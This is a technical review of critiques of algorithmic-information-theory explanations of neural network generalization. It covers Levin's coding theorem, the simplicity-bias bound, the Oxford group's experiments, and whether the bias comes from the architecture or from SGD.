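# Critiques of coding-theorem explanations of neural network generalization

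## The argument from Levin's theorem to deep learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples, and the network generalizes if it then gives correct outputs for other examples. Researchers still dispute why large networks generalize. One family of explanations draws on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The central result is a theorem Leonid Levin published in the 1970s, which shows that a computer running random programs produces simple outputs far more often than complex ones. Since 2018, Ard Louis and his co-workers at the University of Oxford have argued that random weights favour simple functions in much the same way, and that networks generalize because the patterns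 in real data are also simple.

### The generalization puzzle

Large networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error only for a learner that chooses from a limited set of functions. A learner that can fit anything can also fit noise, so there is no reason to trust its predictions.

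Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. With the training settings unchanged, the networks still fit the training set perfectly, but they were wrong on 90% of new images, the same rate as blind guessing. Yet the same kinds of network predict well when they train on the true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that this result rules out saving the classical guarantee by assuming that training only ever reaches a small subset of the functions a network could compute. A learner confined to such a subset could not have fitted the random labels.

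A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit its training data would do no better than chance on new inputs. For example, a function that takes seven yes-or-no values and returns a yes-or-no answer has 128 possible inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that if the training set contains 64 of these inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) agree with every training label, one for each way of labelling the other 64. Exactly half of these functions answer yes at any given input outside the training set. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version, for any finite number of inputs and labels, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

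An interpolating network, one that fits every training example, can generalize only if something makes it favour some of the fitting functions over the rest. This preference is called an inductive bias. The puzzle is where the bias comes from and why it suits photographs and handwriting.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. Switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two computers but not on x. This constant is negligible when K(x) is very large.

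The algorithmic probability of x, written m(x), is the probability that the computer outputs x when fed random bits in place of a program. The theory uses computers on which no valid program is the beginning of another. A particular program of length L therefore turns up with probability 2^(-L), and m(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that output x.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) cannot be smaller than that. Levin proved the harder direction, that it cannot be much larger either:

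2^(-K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x)+c)

where c does not depend on x. Equivalently, -log2 m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant. This is Levin's coding theorem. One might have imagined a string with no short program but so many long ones that it came up often anyway. There are no such strings: as *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) puts the result in words, a string with many programs also has a short one.

A short program can print a string of 128 zeros. It needs only the number 128, which takes about 7 bits, and an instruction to print that many zeros. A string produced by 128 coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as itself. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one 128-bit string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits. Leaving constants aside, the string of zeros has a probability of around 2^(-7), or 1 in 128, and the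 coin-toss string has a probability of around 2^(-128), or 3 in 10^39.

Leaving constants aside matters a lot for strings of only 128 bits, the length used in the main neural network experiment. A universal computer could have a built-in instruction for printing that very coin-toss string, and on that machine the string would be simple. The theorem would still hold, because the constant would account for the difference.

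### The simplicity-bias bound

Levin's theorem concerns universal computers, and no algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, wanted something that scientists could apply to ordinary maps, by which they meant any fixed computable rule that turns inputs into outputs. If P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input gives the output x, their simplicity-bias bound is

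P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK~(x)+b)

Here K~ is a computable stand-in for K, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. The bound holds for simple maps that meet a few further conditions. Like the probability in Levin's theorem, it falls exponentially as complexity rises. But it is only an upper bound, so a complex output must be rare, while a simple output may be common or rare.

For K~, Dingle and colleagues mostly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of file compression. The compressor reads a string and adds a phrase to its dictionary whenever it reaches a pattern not already there, so repetitive strings produce fewer phrases than irregular ones. Dingle and colleagues counted the phrases reading forwards and backwards, averaged the two counts, and multiplied by log2 of the string's length. For strings of all zeros or all ones, they instead set the value to log2 of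 the length, so 128 zeros score 7.

None of their first applications was a neural network. One was RNA folding, where the input is a sequence of 55 nucleotides and the output is the pattern of the molecule's bonds. Another was a model of the circadian clock with nine differential equations and 15 adjustable parameters, where the output records whether a protein's concentration is rising or falling at each of 50 moments. They also tried a financial model in which a price wanders around its average, and the output records whether the price is above or below that average at each of 40 steps. In all of these, an output's probability fell steeply as its complexity rose, roughly along the line they had predicted. In the RNA map, half of all inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs.

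### Four steps to generalization

A neural network is also an input–output map, if one treats the weights as the input and the whole function the network computes as the output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018, revised 2019) named this the parameter-function map. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute a function f. The paper's argument has four steps.

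1. The parameter-function map is simple, so probable functions are simple. A short program can describe the map: read the list of weights, place them in the network, and work out the answer for every input. A typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2^n bits to write down, far more than the map does once n is large. The simplicity-bias bound should therefore apply, and a function with a high P(f) must have a low complexity.

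2. Networks are strongly biased. Step 1 does not deliver this. A map that gave every function the same minute probability would satisfy the bound perfectly well, so the bias has to come from observation.

3. Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region roughly in proportion to volume. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The zero-error region is the set of all weight settings that fit the training data. P(f) measures how much of the space of weights belongs to f. If training ends up anywhere in the zero-error region with about equal chance, it finds each fitting function with a probability proportional to P(f).

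4. Real targets are simple. The rule that connects photographs to their labels has a great deal of structure, so a learner with a preference for simple functions is looking in the right place.

If all four hold, a network trained on real data will tend to find a simple function that fits, and that function will often be close to the true one.

The strength of the bias matters as much as its direction. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. Mingard and colleagues observe that if P(f) halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With a noticeably weaker bias, the network would be more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one because there are so many more complex functions, even though each is less probable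 than any simple one.

### The Boolean experiment

For most networks, nobody can measure P(f) directly because there are too many functions for any of them to appear twice in a sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a very small network, with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one Boolean output. The units were ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits by listing the network's outputs for all 128 inputs in a fixed order, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network could express almost all of them.

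Valle Pérez and colleagues then drew weights at random, up to 10^10 times, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly have produced no repeats, but some functions appeared many times. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The shape of the weight distribution made very little difference.

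The paper's most quoted number, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude in P(f), is an extrapolation from this fit. A sample of 10^10 is too small to measure probabilities below 10^(-10), so the experiment covers at most ten orders of magnitude. The other 29 or so depend on the assumption that Zipf's law holds down to the least probable function. Under that assumption, the range follows from arithmetic alone, because Zipf's law makes the first of 2^128 ranked functions 2^128 times as probable as the last. The fit deserves some credit because it had no adjustable parameters, but the experiment established an enormous bias only among functions common enough to appear in the sample.

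To find out which functions were common, they plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity for a sample of 10^8 draws. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the points lay below a downward-sloping line, as the bound requires. The same pattern appeared when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how often a small change to the input changes the output.

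They also trained the network on targets of differing complexity. Its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on truly random targets it did no better than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. One would expect both results if the network has a bias toward simple functions. For these experiments they used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong, because ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training set.

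Because a photograph has far more than seven inputs, they also ran a check on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and recorded how each draw sorted the images into two classes. With 2^1000 possible sortings, counting repeats was impractical, so they estimated the probabilities with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The more probable sortings were again simpler, but this time they measured simplicity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that a slight alteration would push into the other class. This measure is closer to smoothness than to program length, so the result supports a bias towards smooth functions more directly than it supports any claim about Kolmogorov complexity.

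Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the prior to derive an upper bound on expected error from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory. The bound is lower when the prior gives more probability to the functions that fit the training data. With 10,000 training examples in two classes, their convolutional network had an error of 2.3% on MNIST handwritten digits, against a bound of 13.4%, and 32.0% on CIFAR-10, against a bound of 48.5%. Guessing would give an error of 50%.

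### Where the criticisms fall

Some of the plainest criticism comes from the Oxford group itself. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) concede, against step 1, that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The proof does not cover the success of Lempel-Ziv complexity on 128-bit strings. They add, against step 2, that the bound does not explain why networks would be biased in the first place.

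Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, raises a more philosophical objection, which concerns the word "Kolmogorov". He accepts that networks have a prior resembling that of a common compression algorithm, and finds this interesting. But he doubts that it helps to call this prior an approximation to a universal one, since any computable prediction method counts as such an approximation on a suitably chosen universal computer. If he is right, step 1 can still hold as an observation about Lempel-Ziv complexity, but without the support of Levin's theorem.

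Step 3 is the most directly testable, and it divides researchers who locate the bias in the architecture from those who locate it in the optimizer. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, an essay summarising the Oxford group's work, concedes that SGD need not find high-volume functions more often, but presents experiments intended to show that it does. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the spread of the weights after training was ten times smaller than they had assumed, and they took this as a possible sign that SGD adds a useful bias beyond the prior.

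Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn criticize step 4. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links good generalization to the simplicity of an individual function, the way classical theory links it to a limited set of functions. The claim that real targets are simple is then a substantive assumption about the world, which the label "Occam's razor" makes look like a principle of method. Ebtekar and colleagues, who themselves defend algorithmic information theory, make the related point that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some description language. The no free lunch theorems underlie both criticisms, since they imply that no bias helps on every possible target.

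The argument would still have a weakness even if all four steps were true. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the earlier work typically had no way to make the bias much stronger or weaker, and so could not rule out that some other property of the networks was responsible for their good predictions.

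## How the bound used for networks differs from Levin's theorem

Dingle, Camargo and Louis presented their simplicity-bias bound as a weaker form of Levin's theorem for computable maps. This difference matters a great deal for neural networks because the bound, unlike the theorem, doesn't guarantee that simple outputs are common.

### Deriving the bound

Dingle and colleagues consider a map g that turns n-bit strings into outputs, and bound the complexity of an output x by describing a program that prints it. The program contains a description of g and the number n. It runs g on all 2^n inputs and counts how often each output appears, which gives every output's probability. It then uses these probabilities to build a code, a table that assigns each output a different bit string, with shorter strings for more probable outputs. A standard method gives x a code word of about -log2 P(x) bits,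 where P(x) is the probability of x, so an output with probability 1/1,024 gets about 10 bits. The last part of the program is the code word for x, which the program looks up in the table to print x.

For a neural network this program would take absurdly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only length. The shortest program for x can be no longer than this one, so:

K(x) ≤ K(g) + K(n) - log2 P(x) + O(1)

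Here O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Rearranging gives the upper bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1))

The proof shows only that if g and n have short descriptions compared with x, then P(x) cannot be much larger than 2^(-K(x)). The version that researchers plot against data replaces K with K~ and adds the constants a and b. Dingle and colleagues call this version their "central ansatz", meaning a form they assumed and then tested.

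### Probable functions are simple, but simple functions may be rare

The derivation shows that a probable output has a short program, but it does not show the converse, that an output with a short program is probable.

Levin's theorem includes a lower bound on the probability of x because a universal machine can run the shortest program for x, and that program alone gives x a probability of at least 2^(-K(x)). A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers, and its weights cannot express every program. A function with a very short program may need precise, and therefore rare, weights, or the network may be unable to compute it at all.

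Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) argue in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that the upper bound is more fundamental than the lower bound. A simple map that often produced a particular complex output would in effect be creating information. A simple output can be rare without raising this problem.

The explanation of generalization needs the missing lower bound, though. A network will learn a simple target from a modest number of examples only if random weights produce that target, or something close to it, reasonably often. The upper bound rules out complex competitors with a high prior, but it doesn't guarantee that the target itself has a high enough prior. Later work can obscure this limitation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), for example, credits Valle Pérez and colleagues with theoretical as well as empirical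 support for an exponential relation between a function's probability and its complexity, but the theoretical support is only for an upper bound.

### A simple map that learns nothing

A constructed example shows how little the bound guarantees. Suppose a "network" has 384 weights, each a random bit, and computes a function of seven yes-or-no inputs. The function's truth table, which lists its answer to every possible input, has 128 entries. Each entry has its own three weights, and the answer is the majority value among them.

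This map is very simple, since the last two sentences describe it completely. It is highly redundant, because 2^384 weight settings produce only 2^128 functions. It is also nonlinear, because flipping one weight changes an entry only if the other two weights that determine that entry disagree. Yet every function has the same probability, 2^(-128), because three random bits have a majority of ones exactly half the time, so each entry is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

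The bound holds for this map. A typical function has a complexity of about 128 bits, and its probability is about as high as the bound allows. The function that always answers "no" has a complexity of a few bits, so the bound permits a high probability, but it is as rare as every other function. If one keeps only the weight settings that agree with 64 training examples, the weights behind the other 64 entries remain random, so the learner fits its training data perfectly but its answers on all other inputs are random.

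Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the arguments behind the bound "do not prove that maps are biased". They claim only that if a suitable map is biased, the bias will follow the bound. Alaskandarani and Dingle accordingly list both strong bias and a simple map as prerequisites for simplicity bias.

Some real learning systems behave much like the constructed one. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) examined quantum circuits with adjustable settings, which researchers train much as they train ordinary networks. When the data were entered using a method called basis encoding, random settings produced simple and complex functions in about the same proportions as picking functions uniformly at random. With other encodings, the circuits favored simple functions, as ordinary networks do. The bias therefore depended on the encoding, and one cannot infer it from the fact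 that a short program can describe the circuit.

### From the proof to the plotted line

Dingle and colleagues attach five conditions to the bound. The map must be simple, have many more inputs than outputs, have many outputs, be nonlinear, and be "well behaved", which means that it does not mainly produce outputs that look random but have short programs. Valle Pérez and colleagues examine these conditions for neural networks and find all five plausible. The first and last are harder to grant than the other three, which are straightforward.

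The first condition requires K(g) to be much smaller than the complexity of a typical output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the description of a network grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, while the descriptions of the functions grow far faster. This is true for large networks, but their main experiment used seven inputs, and a function of seven inputs takes only 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text, to write down. Sixteen characters of any ordinary programming language are too few to specify a network with two hidden layers of 40 units and the distribution of its weights. Once K(g) and the other overheads reach 128 bits, the proved bound only limits the probability of a typical function to at most 1, which is true of any probability.

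A misprint in the paper's appendix obscures this by giving the length of a typical function as 2^(2^n) bits instead of 2^n bits. 2^(2^n) is the number of functions of n inputs. One could also shrink K(g) by choosing a universal computer with neural networks built in, but K would then measure simplicity relative to neural networks, a difficulty close to Sterkenburg's objection about universal priors.

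With 20 inputs, a function takes about a million bits to specify, so the overheads hardly matter and the proof is informative, but counting functions directly is infeasible. The measurements come from a network too small for the proof to be informative. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their other applications. They find it surprising that the bound works so well for small systems, and they conjecture that it holds approximately even well outside the range where they can prove it.

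Experiments by Dingle and colleagues provide independent evidence that the simplicity of the map matters. Their map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32-by-32 table of random entries, each 1 or -1, and records which of the results are negative. The map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The theory predicts this failure because describing the table takes 1,024 bits, while an output has only 32. When they built each row by shifting the one above it, so that the first row determined the whole table, simplicity bias appeared, but only if the first row was very simple.

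The fifth condition, good behaviour, concerns the replacement of Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel-Ziv complexity. Any string that a compressor can shorten has a short program, but the reverse is not always true. The digits of π have a short program, but a compressor can't shorten them, so their Lempel-Ziv score is high. A map could produce such strings often without violating the proved bound, but it would violate the plotted version, which uses K~. The plotted version is therefore a stronger claim, and the fifth condition assumes that the difference does not matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this condition perhaps the least understood of the five. As evidence that networks satisfy it, they report seeing no function with both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score. That observation is reasonable, but it is also the result that the bound is supposed to predict.

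When the string is a truth table, its Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not part of the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues used ordinary numerical order and judged the effect negligible for simple orderings. The measure also misses some structure, since some of their target functions had the maximum Lempel-Ziv score without being truly random. The network still did well on these functions, which they took as a sign that its bias follows a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv. That may be true, but the experiment does not identify which notion the bias follows.

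The constants a and b move the bound further from Levin's theorem. In the derivation, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling, which corresponds to a = 1. Dingle and colleagues set a to log2 of the number of outputs, divided by the largest K~ among them, and set b to 0 unless sampled data suggest another value. With b = 0, the ceiling falls from 1 for an output of zero complexity to the average output probability for the most complex output. This method gave a = 0.32 for RNA folding, so each extra bit of K~ lowers the ceiling by only about a fifth, and a = 0.13 for a model of plant growth. These values are below 1 partly because a corrects for the scale of the Lempel-Ziv score, which can exceed the length of the string.

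When a and b come from counting outputs, the line is a real prediction, because points could land above it. Some studies instead fit the line to the data. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026), which applies the bound to cubes that stick together into larger shapes, draws the closest line that has every plotted point on or below it, so no plotted point can break the bound. The evidence is that the upper edge of the plotted points falls roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

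The remaining difference is minor. The proof enumerates a finite list of inputs, whereas theorists usually treat weights as real numbers. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the list is finite in practice. The weights also need not be equally likely, as long as their distribution has a short description.

### The exchange under Skalse's post

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Oxford group's 2019 paper on low-entropy functions, defended the group's work in a forum post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. In the discussion of the post in 2020 and 2021, one commenter restated the argument without the vocabulary of algorithmic information theory. In this version, probable things have short code words, so probable functions have short programs, and one should expect short programs to generalize. The commenter found the argument unpersuasive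 in this form and thought it would apply to "literally any machine learning algorithm".

Skalse accepted the restatement but not the conclusion. The argument applies only to a learner with many more parameter settings than functions, a parameter-function map that is simple compared with the functions, and a bias in some direction. Not every algorithm meets these requirements. He saw some generality as an advantage. In both neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows, so one might expect the two to share a mechanism.

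He also conceded that the argument gives only a loose reason not to be surprised that simple functions take up more of the space of weights. He called it "essentially just an intuition pump" for real networks, because the theorem assumes a finite set of parameters. He noted too that it applies in exactly the same way to every network architecture, although convolutional and recurrent networks clearly have different biases. This last concession is the most damaging, because it means the argument cannot explain why one architecture generalizes better than another on the same data.

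Skalse then offered counterexamples to the idea that every simple function is common. One is the identity function, which copies a string of bits from input to output. It has a very short program, but an ordinary fully connected network has trouble learning it. If the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, the network does not reliably copy even ones. The weights have no compact way to represent the function, since the network must set up the copying of each bit separately. Skalse said the same of recognizing palindromes. Another participant suggested a broader class, procedures that repeat one step many times. A short program can use a loop, but a feedforward network needs separate circuitry for each repetition. One reply was that such a procedure has a low Kolmogorov complexity but needs a large circuit.

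### Simple outputs that random inputs rarely produce

Skalse's examples fit a pattern found well beyond neural networks. Alaskandarani and Dingle found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map in which researchers had studied simplicity bias, including the neural networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Plots of probability against complexity are typically triangular, with some points along the upper bound and many others far below it, especially at low complexity.

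One of their examples uses economic data from the World Bank, converted into strings in which 1 means a value is above the series' average. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones has the same Lempel-Ziv score as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle. The first string is about a thousand times more common because any steadily growing quantity produces it, while the second requires one very low value in the middle of a long stretch of high ones.

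Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable by always choosing the simpler one. When the outputs came from random inputs, this was right 78% to 82% of the time across four maps, compared with 50% for guessing. When they drew pairs uniformly from the list of outputs, accuracy ranged from 63% to 80%. The 63% figure came from the only map they had sampled thoroughly, and they expected the figures for the other maps to be somewhat too high.

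An earlier result limits how often outputs fall far below the bound. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) proved in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* that such outputs can come only from unusually simple inputs. One can identify any input by its output and its position among the inputs that share that output. If the output is simple and few inputs produce it, both parts of this description are short, so the input must be simple too. Because simple inputs are scarce, outputs at least D bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(-D+1), ignoring constants, or roughly 0.2% for D = 10. They tested this limit on systems including a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, and the two-layer network from 2018.

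Random weights will therefore seldom produce a simple but improbable function. This applies to typical draws, but it does not help with a target that happens to be one of the exceptions. It also does not establish a bias towards simplicity. The same is true of the majority map, where almost every draw gives a complex function whose probability is right at the bound.

Alaskandarani and Dingle argue that, because many simple functions are improbable, networks and nature could both favour simplicity and still favour different functions. If every simple function were probable, the simple functions that networks favour would automatically be the same as those that occur in nature. They write that the possible mismatch weakens the explanation of generalization, and that any match between the two sets would need explaining. The claim that real targets are simple then has to be more specific, saying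 that they are the kind of simple function that networks favour.

### A two-sided theorem for looped networks

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, recovers both directions for a different kind of network and a different quantity. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one position of working memory at each step. This makes them Turing-universal, like the computers in Levin's theorem. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed increment δ, up to a maximum size.

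The quantity is the weight norm, which in its most common form is the sum of the squared weights. Many training methods include weight decay, a small pull of every weight towards zero, which favours a low norm. Musat proves that for the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function f,

(minimum norm) / δ² ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size.

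The proof has two halves. In one, Musat turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. Most of the program's length goes to recording their positions, which takes about log2(n) bits per weight for n nonzero weights. A network with a small norm has few nonzero weights, so its function has a short program. In the other half, he takes the shortest program for a function and stores it in a network as a pattern of zero and nonzero weights, then adds a fixed set of weights that read and run the program. Every simple function therefore has a network with a small norm. The simplicity-bias bound lacks this direction, which holds here because, as in Levin's theorem, the machine can run the shortest program.

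Musat restricts the result to Turing-universal architectures, which excludes ordinary feedforward networks. He expects it to extend to most looped Turing-universal designs. For standard non-looped networks, he points to other work, including a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the weight norm to the size of a logic circuit. Circuit size differs from program length because a short program can repeat a step many times, while a circuit needs gates for each repetition. The theorem also applies only to the network with the lowest possible norm. It leaves open whether training finds that network, and it becomes exact only as complexity grows without limit.

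Musat's results on random sampling are mostly negative. He considers increasingly large looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm shrinks to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. Neither case yields a prior like Levin's through the norm alone, although Musat leaves open whether the first could give a sensible prior over programs in some other way.

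## Whether the bias comes from the architecture or the optimizer

If networks generalize because most of the weight settings that fit the data give simple functions, random sampling should be able to replace gradient descent. One could draw weights at random until a draw gets every training example right, a method researchers call guess and check. It favors some fitting functions over others only because random weights produce them more often, so if it generalizes, the reason is the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The bias comes from the architecture if gradient descent finds the same functions about equally often, but the optimizer adds a bias of its own if gradient descent finds functions that generalize better.

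Random sampling becomes impractical as the training set grows. Random guessing fits n yes-or-no labels once in 2^n tries on average, and although randomly sampled networks do better than that on real data, the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with n. Researchers have therefore either estimated the result of random sampling mathematically or used tiny training sets, and the two approaches have led to different conclusions.

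### The comparison on 10,000 images

In the main experiment of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They trained it a million times from random starting weights and stopped each run once the network fitted every training image. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30. They then recorded how often each function appeared.

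For the other side of the comparison, they used a Gaussian process. If the layers of a random network are infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose correlations one can calculate from the architecture. Conditioning a Gaussian distribution on known values is a standard calculation, so they could draw a million samples that already fitted the training data.

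The two methods agreed closely. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. Only about one in 10^25 possible labellings of the 100 test images gets three or fewer wrong, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the possible labellings.

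Mingard and his co-authors found similar agreement with other optimizers, with pictures of clothing and with film reviews. In one case they changed the architecture of a convolutional network by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. This lowered the network's error on clothing from 2.25% to 1.96% and made the best function they had found more probable under both methods. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias, though they allow for "second order differences" that depend on settings such as the batch size.

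Two features of the design weaken this conclusion. First, the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Second, the calculation in the main experiment treats the labels as the numbers -1 and 1 and conditions on outputs close to those values, rather than only on correct labels. The random side of the comparison therefore excludes networks that get a training image barely right, which guess and check would accept. SGD also tends to move away from such networks.

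In 2018, the Oxford group found that SGD leaves the weights much less spread out than they had assumed, which is harder to reconcile with the bias coming from the architecture. With the narrower spread, their bounds on the error rose above 50%, the error rate of random guessing on a two-class problem. In the small Boolean network, the close match between trained networks and the Gaussian process became much worse when they reduced the assumed spread from 10 to 1. They suggested that SGD might favour flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, more than the volume of those regions would justify. They also warned that the spread after training may differ from that of the prior that best describes SGD, so the finding suggests an optimizer bias without measuring it.

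### Weakening the simplicity bias on purpose

Testing whether simplicity makes the two samplers generalize requires changing the strength of the bias and observing the effect, because agreement between the samplers does not show the cause. Mingard and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with tanh units, which map any number into the range from -1 to 1. In a deep tanh network, a wider spread of random weights produces a more chaotic function, in which a small change to the input can flip the output.

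The network had seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of width 40, and the standard deviation of its weights ranged from 1 to 8. It was trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, from 1,000 random initializations, and tested on the other 64. For simple targets, the network did much better with a standard deviation of 1 than with a standard deviation of 8. It usually settled on functions simpler than the target at 1 and more complex than the target at 8. On very complex targets, it did badly at both values.

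Surprisingly, the network with a spread of 8 also has a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That probability is still only about 3 in 10^14, far too low for these functions to show up in their 10^8 random draws.

Such a large bias can still fail because it has to keep pace with the 2^K growth in the number of functions. If each function of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(-aK), the combined probability of all the functions at that level is proportional to

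2^K × 2^(-aK) = 2^((1-a)K)

The exact balance described earlier is the case a = 1. At a = 0.8, the functions of complexity 120 have a combined weight of 2^24, compared with 2^4 for those of complexity 20. A random network is then 2^20, or about a million, times more likely to compute a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20. If the probability falls by a factor of 10^25, or about 2^83, over 128 bits of complexity, a is only about 0.65.

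The measurements fit this account. With a spread of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, but with a spread of 8 it was heavily concentrated on complex functions. Mingard and colleagues then multiplied these totals by the chance that the most accurate functions at each level would fit a random training set. The product used no information from the training algorithm, yet it predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

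They also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the complexity of the target, the error grew steadily for a learner with no bias but hardly changed for the network with a spread of 1, since that network rarely learned the complex functions even when they were available.

The spread of the initial weights determines both the prior and where training starts. In their reply to a referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team report that the spread barely affects the prior over functions in ReLU networks. Yet a larger spread still made generalization worse when they trained these networks with a squared-error loss. With the more usual cross-entropy loss, the networks continued to perform well. Some of the harm from large initial weights can therefore come from training alone. The main result probably still holds, because the tanh experiment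 used cross-entropy loss and the prediction from the prior succeeded, but changing the spread can affect more than the bias toward simplicity.

### The referees' dispute over the toy network

One referee thought the paper "very far away" from the journal's standard. The referee objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network on seven Boolean inputs in practice, and that the results on images were too preliminary to support a general claim. The referee also thought the title would have been more accurate as a question about whether that one small network showed evidence of an Occam's razor.

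The team defended their use of a small network, but did not persuade the referee. They compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified magnet that physicists use to study real ones. They argued that the puzzle is fully present in the small network because it can express every possible function of its inputs and does overfit with the wrong spread of weights. They also pointed to Gaussian process calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave similar results, and added an experiment with 128 inputs. In that experiment, an ordinary network generalized on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger spread of weights did not generalize at all.

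The reply answers the objection that the effect exists only in a tiny network, but it gives less support to the quantitative claim that the prior exactly offsets the growth in the number of functions. With 128 inputs there are 2^(2^128) functions, and even one of them has too many outputs to list. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper shows that a wider spread gives more complex random functions and higher error, but it measures complexity by the critical sample ratio and cannot repeat the full prediction.

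Another referee raised an arguably harder objection. Theorists already understand infinitely wide networks fairly well. Such a network generalizes when the target lines up with the patterns its Gaussian process favours, so perhaps little of the puzzle remains. The team replied that this theory can calculate the error but doesn't explain why networks and real tasks line up. They also said they were addressing only why large networks generalize at all, not what makes one network better than another. The referee was satisfied and recommended publication. The published paper accordingly says that SGD probably contributes useful biases of its own by enabling feature learning, in which a network develops new internal representations of its data.

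### Not every architecture favours simple functions

The tanh results suggest that simplicity bias is not a general property of neural networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on untrained networks. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the outputs by how quickly they oscillated, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor could shrink them. The three measures agreed closely.

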